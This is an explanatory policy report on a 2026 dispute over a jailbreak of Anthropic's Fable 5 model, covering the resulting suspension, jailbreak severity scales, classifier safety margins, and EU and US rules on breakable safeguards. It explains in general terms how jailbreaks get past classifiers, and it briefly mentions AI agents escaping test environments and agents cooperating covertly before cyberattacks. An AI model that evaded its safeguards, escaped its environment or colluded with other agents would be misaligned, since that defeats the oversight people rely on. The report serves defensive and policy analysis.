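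Amazon's researchers used a different technique. According to Anthropic, their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might use to break into a system. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. US officials learned of the report and called Anthropic repeatedly on Friday, June 12.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company received a directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 that afternoon. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

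### Two accounts of the dispute

A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official said the company had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. According to the source, the first call included no details of the problem, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

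Both sides could be partly right. A company that asks for evidence before withdrawing its main product may seem dismissive to officials who think they have an emergency. The officials may also have expected a faster response than usual, since several sources told Fox Business that the government had described this release as the first test of a new executive order on AI. Neither side has published a record of the calls, and the most important missing fact about them is what officials told Anthropic before the directive arrived.

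The two sides also disagreed about what the jailbreak gave access to. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed showed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It later reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find them. All eight models it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5.

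If Anthropic's tests are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But that doesn't show what else the technique could have made the model do. Even a highly skilled jailbroken model will find only simple flaws in code that has no others. A better test would apply the same technique to code whose flaws only a Mythos-level model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities, but its public account doesn't describe such a test. Officials may have reasoned that a prompt that got the model to reveal easy flaws despite the classifiers might also work for hard ones. That would have been a sensible reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence that the model's full abilities were exposed.

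| Claim | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard on Fable 5 | Both sides |
| The workaround opened up Mythos 5's full hacking abilities | Fox Business, without a named source |
| Weaker models could produce the same results | Anthropic, from its own tests |
| Anthropic brushed off the first warnings | Unnamed sources, whom an unnamed source close to the company contradicts |
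| Government testers think Fable 5's safeguards are extremely strong | Anthropic, describing the testers' view |

The government didn't publish the directive, the reasons for it or its legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out soon afterwards. Amazon says it doesn't share details of its discussions with governments about security risks. Two weeks after the suspension, CNAS still described the jailbreak's severity as contested. Anthropic had complained that it was given only "verbal evidence", while the administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". The partner's credibility is a good reason to take the report seriously, but it doesn't show how dangerous the jailbreak was.

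### What outside experts made of it

According to Just Security, the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but an order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. Commerce hasn't explained publicly how a technique for finding software flaws would fall under the Act.

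Some observers suspected a political motive. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and the Pentagon had later declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former policy adviser in the administration, wrote on X that it was hard to tell whether the directive was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He called it "simply cartoonish" either way. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. His argument has some merit, because Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely. But that warning was about the model without its safeguards, and the dispute was about whether the safeguards had failed.

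Anthropic's best argument was about consistency. It wrote that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". In April 2026, UK AISI's testers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which is more serious than a narrow one, yet GPT-5.5 was still on sale in June. The comparison isn't exact, because Mythos 5 is better at hacking than GPT-5.5, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 could unlock more. A government could reasonably set a stricter standard for a more capable model, but it would need to state the standard.

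### The return

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and worked with the government on the classifier that blocks the reported technique. On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The controls on both models ended on June 30, after what CyberScoop described as an agreement with the Commerce Department on new guardrails. Users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

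Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His statement didn't include the findings. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and considered both "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the original safeguards, it is hard to see why the model had to be withdrawn while Anthropic improved them. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, so it may leave out reservations.

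*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in independent tests in July. The new classifier was already in place by then, so the tests can't establish how secure the model was on June 12.

Lifting the controls doesn't settle who was right either. Officials may have concluded that the new classifier fixed a serious problem, or that the problem had never been serious. The public still can't tell what would lead to another withdrawal. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced models in August but decided not to release it.

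### Whether entering the safety margin is a breach

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 depends on the safety margin, the band of requests that its classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (clearly harmless) to 100 (clearly harmful), and danger begins at 60. If the developer blocks everything above 30, the band from 30 to 60 is the margin.

Suppose an attacker finds a way to disguise requests that lowers their scores by 20 points. A request that should score 45 now scores 25, so the classifier lets it through, but one that should score 75 now scores 55 and is still blocked. In this example, the margin lets the classifier block every dangerous request as long as the disguise lowers scores by less than 30 points. A disguise that lowered them by 50 points would get both requests through.

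This protection also hinders honest users. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that when Fable 5 was asked for recent research on jailbreaks for the article, the classifiers handed the question to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic says that no jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 got much further than the margin. Entering the margin counts as a breach if the word covers any way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon's technique was a breach in this sense, because the classifiers let through work that they should have blocked, and Anthropic accepts this when it calls such cases "minor jailbreaks". Entering the margin doesn't count if a breach means that someone obtained dangerous help.

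Governments have a good reason not to punish every entry, because a developer could avoid the penalty by shrinking the margin. If it blocked only requests above 60, the request that should score 45 would be permitted, and getting an answer to it wouldn't count as a jailbreak. The developer would then report fewer breaches, but a disguise that lowered a request's score by even a few points could be enough to obtain something dangerous.

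An entry is still a warning, because it shows that a technique can lower scores. Testers then need to find out by how much, and the amount may differ between kinds of request. A technique might lower the scores of harmless-looking requests by 20 points and those of one kind of dangerous request by 70. Testers therefore have to try it on requests well inside the dangerous range before calling it minor.

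Anthropic's own categories also complicate its account of the Amazon case. In a list published after the model returned, Anthropic treats finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find as low-risk work, much of which falls in the safety margin. It classes developing exploits as high-risk work, which it expects the classifiers to block because such work closely resembles a real attack. The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report fit the low-risk category, but the code that demonstrated an exploit seems closer to the high-risk one. Anthropic can still call it minor because much weaker models could write the same code, but that argument concerns how much an attacker gained rather than whether the classifiers were meant to block the request.

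For vulnerability finding, where the dangerous range begins depends on other companies' products. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to let it find the rest. Someone who asks the model to check a program for flaws usually doesn't know in advance how hard they will be to find, and a classifier can't determine this from the request alone. A classifier that checks the answer has more information, but it would still have to estimate what rival models could have found.

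### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

With that list, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported it on July 3. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, and wants developers and governments to use the same terms when the next jailbreak appears. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes:

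- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other public models. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out what works.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
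- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. The skill in question is skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

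Adding the scores gives a level of 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, the rater assigns level 0 without scoring anything else.

Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as one that reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak.

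The draft clarifies what the two sides disagreed about in June. If weaker models could do everything that Amazon's technique unlocked, the technique had zero capability gain and was a level 0 jailbreak. If it gave access to Mythos 5's full abilities, it would score near the top for capability gain and probably for breadth. The scale couldn't have settled which was true, but with it both sides would have known to look to the same test, a comparison with other models across a range of tasks.

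The rule about zero also makes the first axis, capability gain, far more important than the others. A public technique that works on many tasks at the first try collects points on the other three axes if raters give it even the smallest capability gain above zero, but it collects no points at all if they give it zero. A small disagreement about capability gain could therefore move a jailbreak by more than one level.

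Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had used a jailbroken model to find Log4Shell that month, and no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that produced essentially the same output today would be rated level 0, because every scanner detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero.

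### Other scales

CNAS proposed its own four axes during the suspension. Three of them largely match Anthropic's, but the fourth, depth, does not.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the jailbreak unlocks, compared with what is already available? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| For how many requests or tasks does it work? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much effort does an attack take once the technique is known? | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
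| How many people can get the technique? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it keep working through a long conversation or agent task? | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that works for one answer and then stops is of limited help to someone who wants an agent to break into a network over several hours. In UK AISI's work on Fable 5, testers took hours to get past the safeguards in a single exchange but days to do so in agent tasks.

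In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum also proposed a rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely resemble the first three of Anthropic's axes, so the industry seems to be settling on similar ones.

Both industry proposals borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS base score measures the damage a flaw could do in a vulnerable system, so Log4Shell's base score of 10 didn't fall when scanners became able to detect it. Anthropic's scale instead measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, so the rating has to change as attackers' other tools change.

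Security teams have learned not to rely on a CVSS base score alone. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* warns that the score does not account for a particular deployment, and advises users to add measures of the current threat and their own systems. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by severity score alone worked no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS.

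Jailbreak ratings will have the same weakness if people use them alone. A technique that makes a customer-service chatbot write something embarrassing might also make an agent with access to a company's servers shut them down, but Anthropic's draft gives it the same level in both cases. The deployer, who knows what the agent can reach, would have to work out the risk in each case, and Resilient Cyber expects most organisations won't.

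### Developers rating their own failures

The draft doesn't require an outsider to do the scoring, and developers have an interest in low scores because a high one could bring bad publicity, expensive repairs or another government order. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers already contest the severity of the jailbreaks that FAR.AI reports to them, set their own timetables for fixes, and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding.

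The rule against lowering a calculated level offers only a little protection, because the developer also chooses the four scores used to calculate it. In June, Anthropic chose which models to compare with Fable 5, ran the comparison and announced the result. It may well have done this fairly. It named the models, which helps outsiders check the result, but they would also need Amazon's prompts and the code that the researchers tested.

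Moving the scale to an industry group of developers, such as the Forum, wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. Resilient Cyber would prefer a body with wider membership, such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance and is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. That project's founding members include the newsletter's author and people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the National Security Agency. The companies would still have influence, but they would have to persuade people who don't sell models.

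### Ratings that fall as other models improve

Log4Shell shows a weakness of measuring capability gain against whatever else is available. Suppose five companies release models that are equally good at hacking in the same month, and someone jailbreaks all five. Each company can rate its own jailbreak at level 0 because the other four models offer the same capability, even though attackers are much better off than they were a month earlier.

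The least secure product can also set the baseline for rating jailbreaks of other models. If one company releases a skilled model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of better-protected models get lower ratings, because an attacker could use the poorly protected model instead. Open-weight models have the same effect, so if a company published one with hacking skills close to those of Mythos 5, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that had deserved a high rating would deserve a lower one.

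The falling rating is the right one for deciding how urgently to fix a single jailbreak, because a fix achieves little if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere at the same price. But a government that wants to know how much danger models create in total also needs a rating measured against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the start of 2026. Publishing both ratings would let the government distinguish a harmless jailbreak from a harmful one that has become common.

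Raters also have to decide what "the same help" means. A weaker model might find a flaw that Fable 5 finds, but only after a hundred times as many attempts, or only when an expert points it at the right file. Anthropic's definition counts greatly speeding up an expert as a capability gain, so a jailbreak shouldn't score zero just because another model can eventually produce the same output. Even developers haven't settled which baseline to use. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice an open question a year before the Fable 5 dispute.

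### Low ratings that combine

Suppose one jailbreak gets a model to find a flaw in a company's network, a second gets it to write the exploit, and a third gets it to hide the intrusion. Each may deserve a low rating for breadth, and perhaps for capability gain, because it helps with only one stage of the attack, but someone who has all three can carry out the whole attack.

Anthropic's draft lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's level if it combines with other unfixed ones to create a much greater risk. But they first have to notice the connection, which is hardest for the jailbreaks that pose the least risk on their own. If reviewers rate a jailbreak level 0 and file the report as informational, they may never compare it with the others. Developers could make this less likely by keeping a list of unfixed jailbreaks, including those at level 0, and testing whether each new one creates a much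 greater risk when combined with them.

No single developer can do this for the whole market. An attacker could find the flaw with one company's model and write the exploit with another's, using a minor jailbreak on each. Each company would see only its half of the attack and could honestly give the jailbreak of its own model a low rating.

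## How law and policy can treat the jailbreaks that remain

Developers can't find every jailbreak, so governments have to decide how to treat models that people can still jailbreak. Some people would keep the most dangerous models off the market, while others think rules about safeguards are pointless. Each view depends on assumptions that are true of only some models and attackers. The laws in force in late 2026 take neither position and mostly require developers to assess and manage risks, without specifying how hard a model must be to jailbreak.

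### Two arguments from the same observation

Both arguments start from findings like the one in *State of Jailbreaks*, where Davies's team jailbroke every frontier (most capable) model it tested.

The argument for prohibition is:

1. Someone can break the safeguards on any released model.
2. Breaking them on some models would give that person the means to cause a catastrophe.
3. Some of the people who got those means would use them and succeed.
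4. Developers should therefore not release such models.

The argument against regulation is:

1. Someone can break the safeguards on any released model.
2. Safeguards that someone can break don't prevent harm.
3. Laws that require safeguards therefore achieve nothing.

The claim that breakable safeguards don't prevent harm is the weakest premise in either argument. It would be true only if everyone who wanted to misuse a model could afford to break its safeguards, and the cost of doing so varies more than a hundredfold between products.

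For example, suppose that 1,000 people a year want a model's help with a mass-casualty attack, and that 1% of those who get help succeed. Without safeguards, we would expect ten successful attacks a year. Safeguards that stopped 99% of these people would reduce that to one attack every ten years. This is an enormous benefit, so the argument against regulation fails. But one attack every ten years might still be intolerable, so the argument for prohibition could survive. The example assumes that safeguards stop skilled and unskilled attackers equally often. If the most skilled people are the ones who get through, more than 1% of them will succeed, and the safeguards will prevent less harm.

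The argument for prohibition depends first on how much a model adds to people's ability to do harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is a good reason for caution, but weaker than evidence that the models would help. Companies also disagree about how much help is too much. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the levels of hacking ability at which its members take extra precautions. Amazon counts only help beyond "other publicly available research or tools", and several others use words such as "significant" that nobody has defined precisely.

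It also depends on what else stands in an attacker's way. Someone with accurate instructions for growing a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and has to avoid attracting attention, while someone with working attack code may need only a target. But software companies can repair the flaw the code exploits. One of Meta's thresholds takes this into account by covering a model that finds and exploits critical flaws "before defenders can find and patch them", so the same model might be acceptable if defenders had it first.

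Safeguards work best against novices, who may also gain the most from a model's help. A government's hackers can spend far more than seven hours looking for a jailbreak, though they may gain less from it. The Forum notes that most companies' thresholds focus on low-skilled attackers and barely cover the most skilled groups, which could do the most damage. Companies also haven't settled how to compare a small gain for thousands of novices with a large gain for one group.

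The argument for prohibition is therefore strongest for a model that would give novices most of the help they need to cause a catastrophe in a field with few other obstacles. It is weaker for a model that somewhat speeds up work experts could already do, especially if withholding the model would also deprive defenders of it.

### Rules a government could choose

A government doesn't have to choose between prohibiting a model and leaving it alone.

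| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No release while anyone knows of a serious jailbreak | It removes a dangerous product quickly | It rewards developers for not looking |
| Reasonable or state-of-the-art protection | It demands more as defences improve | Even the best current protection may be too weak |
| A minimum attack cost that rises with capability | It ties protection to danger | Cost estimates are uncertain and soon out of date |
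| Dangerous functions for verified users only | Defenders keep their tools | It shuts out honest people without credentials |
| Mandatory reporting and repair deadlines | Developers fix known jailbreaks sooner | It does nothing about jailbreaks that only attackers know |
| Liability for harm | Developers have a financial reason to prevent harm | It may discourage them from recording risks |

The June directive on Fable 5 worked much like a ban on models with a known serious jailbreak. Such a ban would remove most leading models if applied consistently, and it would penalise developers that pay skilled testers, because those developers learn of more jailbreaks. A narrower rule would make more sense, such as requiring a developer to suspend the affected function if a jailbreak gives attackers a large capability gain and the developer can't block it quickly.

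A duty of reasonable protection would be most useful against the weakest products. If rivals already use affordable defences that would stop an attack, a company has little excuse for leaving them out. But the duty gives less guidance to the company with the best defences, which might comply and still have a model that is too dangerous to release.

Requiring models to withstand a minimum amount of attack effort would address that problem. A regulator could set the minimum at ten hours of expert attack for a model that helps novices slightly, and 1,000 hours for one that helps them a great deal. This fits the evidence better than testing whether a model can be jailbroken at all, since every model can be. But estimates of attack effort are still too uncertain, and go out of date too quickly, to serve as a firm legal limit. For now, a regulator could more safely treat a low estimate as a reason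 to investigate.

Restricting access works best for dual-use skills. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* contrasts two companies' choices in spring 2026. OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to block its most dangerous uses, while Anthropic kept Mythos, a model with similar hacking ability, off the public market. A security firm can prove its identity, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may find it harder to do so. Verifying users also doesn't stop prompt injection. If a verified user's agent processes a malicious web page, the attacker may gain use of an account the provider trusts.

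Liability lets a developer choose the cheapest effective protection, since the developer pays only if something goes wrong. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and victims may be unable to prove that the harm wouldn't have happened without a model's help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that developers may avoid documenting risks in case the record helps someone sue them for negligence. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm caused with frontier models. OpenAI withdrew some of that support after a public backlash. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to stay ignorant by treating a quick investigation of a reported jailbreak as evidence of care, and an ignored report as evidence of negligence.

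### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that the models are capable enough to affect public safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. These developers must:

- evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing";
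- "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level";
- report serious incidents to the authorities "without undue delay";
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the equipment it runs on.

The phrase "state of the art" applies here to the testing methods, and the article doesn't specify how far developers must reduce the risks they find. Recital 114 of the EU AI Act, which explains the purpose of these rules, says developers should test a model before its first release and keep assessing risks afterwards. They can use their own testers or outside ones.

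Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that don't follow it must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Companies that sign also commit to a safety framework, which the Commission says is meant to ensure that the risks from their models "are acceptable". The code therefore goes further than the text of Article 55, but much depends on who decides what is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code could influence the minimum standard of practice that other countries expect of developers.

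These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal or recall. The law also lets it request access to a model's source code and appoint independent experts to carry out the tests.

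Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers as graduated, starting with requests for documents. If the Commission learned of a jailbreak like the one Amazon reported, it could ask for the prompts and test results, then have its own experts try the technique on harder tasks. That would be slower than ordering a company to withdraw a model the same afternoon, but it could produce evidence for both sides to examine.

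Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". They must also resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Developers must take measures, "where appropriate", against several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

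This wording fits prompt injection better than jailbreaking. An applicant who hides instructions in a CV is plainly a third party trying to alter the software's output. A recruiter who jailbreaks the same software is less clearly an "unauthorised third party", since the recruiter has permission to use it. The article also requires developers to tell customers how accurate a system is, but not how well it resists attack.

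Article 15 doesn't apply yet because a 2026 law called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. For AI built into products that the EU already regulates, the date is 2 August 2028. Until the rules apply, European companies can deploy an e-mail or recruitment assistant without meeting Article 15's standard for prompt injection.

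### California and New York

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, mainly as a disclosure law. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10^26 computing operations. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the text in the AGORA archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025).

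The framework has to describe how the company reduces catastrophic risks and uses outsiders to test its safeguards. But the law doesn't set a minimum standard for how strong those safeguards must be. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. A company may therefore reduce its risk of a fine by promising less protection.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve at least one of three things:

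- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The human oversight condition leaves a large gap for jailbreaks. If a criminal closely directs a jailbroken model during a cyberattack, the attack doesn't seem to meet the definition, however much damage it does.

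The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available "from a source other than a foundation model". This is a test of capability gain, but unlike Anthropic's severity scale, it can still count a risk when rival models offer the same help.

California law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The list of such incidents doesn't include a jailbreak that hasn't yet hurt anyone. A developer could therefore learn of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons and have no duty under this part of the law to tell the state.

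SB 53 bars companies from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, although it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that claimed nobody could jailbreak its model into helping with biological weapons would have difficulty defending that claim as reasonable.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Davis Wright Tremaine described California's SB 53 as mirroring the bill that New York's legislature had approved. New York's governor signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

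### The executive order and Congress

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, ten days before the directive on Fable 5. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

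The order also calls for a "voluntary framework" under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. Nothing in the final text of this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, although some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

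The benchmark measures what a model can do, and the order doesn't mention jailbreaks or set a standard for safeguards. The framework might, but the government briefed the main AI companies on it privately in August and kept the details secret. Classifying some of the test questions is reasonable, since developers could train models to do well on them and attackers could learn from them. Hiding the criteria for passing is harder to justify, because without them smaller developers don't know what to build and outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies alike.

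Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the arrangement "voluntary in form" but expects it to have mandatory implications. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* notes that the government has already used other powers, including export controls, to restrict access to frontier models. A developer that declined a voluntary review would have reason to fear the same treatment. To press for more openness, Democratic senators asked for a public set of rules, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework.

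Congress hasn't passed a law that resolves these questions. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would make developers keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" certain AI systems. They proposed it after AI agents escaped from companies' test environments, but it would also help if someone published a universal jailbreak that the developer couldn't quickly block. A company could use throttling to restrict one dangerous function without cutting off every customer.

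The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes bipartisan draft legislation that would create national rules for AI and temporarily override some state laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress replaced the state laws with rules that don't cover safeguards, developers could have fewer legal duties than they do now.

### A minimum standard for safeguards

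The EU code and SB 53 both refer to best current practice without listing the attacks a model should withstand. FAR.AI, the group behind the AI Security Leaderboard, published such a list in July 2026 as its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. As Timm and colleagues define the standard, developers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no "known or readily discoverable" attack built from 67 common techniques reliably gets dangerous help from a model. The standard covers help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

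The case for a shared minimum standard is that an attacker refused by one model, such as Fable 5, can try another, such as Grok or Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard for the AI products they buy, use it to decide how to spend limited testing budgets, and refer to it in international agreements. Purchasing rules seem the easiest place to start, because a government can set conditions for its suppliers without a new law covering every model.

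Timm and colleagues recommend several defences that some developers already use:

- monitor the model's private reasoning as well as its answer;
- train classifiers on its internal computations;
- use separate filters for prompts and answers, able to decode common codes and take the whole conversation into account;
- train the model to put its developer's instructions above the user's;
- test combinations of attack techniques as well as single ones.

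None of this requires a scientific breakthrough, but it takes time. Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered defences. OpenAI, for example, already had a layered system for one of its agents in July 2025. A government that adopted the standard should therefore give companies time to comply, but restrict the most dangerous functions in the meantime.

Passing these tests is weak evidence of security, because they left out adaptive attacks and used plain conversations rather than agents with tools. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that someone found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that passed, to help with cyberattacks. Failing is much stronger evidence of insecurity, because it means well-known techniques work with little effort.

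The test also contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would pass. A government that wanted to use it should add a test of legitimate requests, especially for security work. It should also find more than one tester, because FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release and could gain business from a rule that required its own standard. An open standard that several laboratories could apply would reduce that conflict of interest.

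### Reporting and repairing jailbreaks

A minimum standard can't cover techniques that nobody has published, so developers also need to hear from people who discover new ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how difficult it is to report one. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper e-mailed Grok's developer about a universal jailbreak, included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

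They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction. Researchers have to apply to join and sign a confidentiality agreement, and they can't see the criteria the company uses to grade their findings. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has fixed. A researcher who finds a technique that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies.

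After the government's intervention, Anthropic set up a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay, but it shows that a developer can accept reports without silencing the people who submit them.

Google rejects programmes of this kind, saying that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Google may be right about some jailbreaks, but it would still benefit from knowing about them.

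Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

- Confidentiality agreements should protect dangerous outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed period. They should also allow reports to governments and other affected companies.
- Developers should publish their criteria for a serious jailbreak and, ideally, let researchers appeal to an independent expert.
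- Reporting programmes should run all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Companies should regularly share data about jailbreaks and ways to stop them.

Later, they would like an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, and notify every affected company and the relevant governments at once. It would keep each technique confidential for a limited time while companies worked on a fix, then help the researcher publish. It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix. The clearinghouse would be modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, though the tool depends on developers choosing to respond.

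A government could turn parts of this proposal into law by requiring developers to acknowledge reports within days, investigate serious ones, and repair or restrict the affected function by a deadline. The deadline should depend on the danger. A developer might need only hours to disable a function but weeks to retrain a classifier without blocking many more legitimate requests. If the law required a full repair within hours, developers would probably make their filters much too broad.

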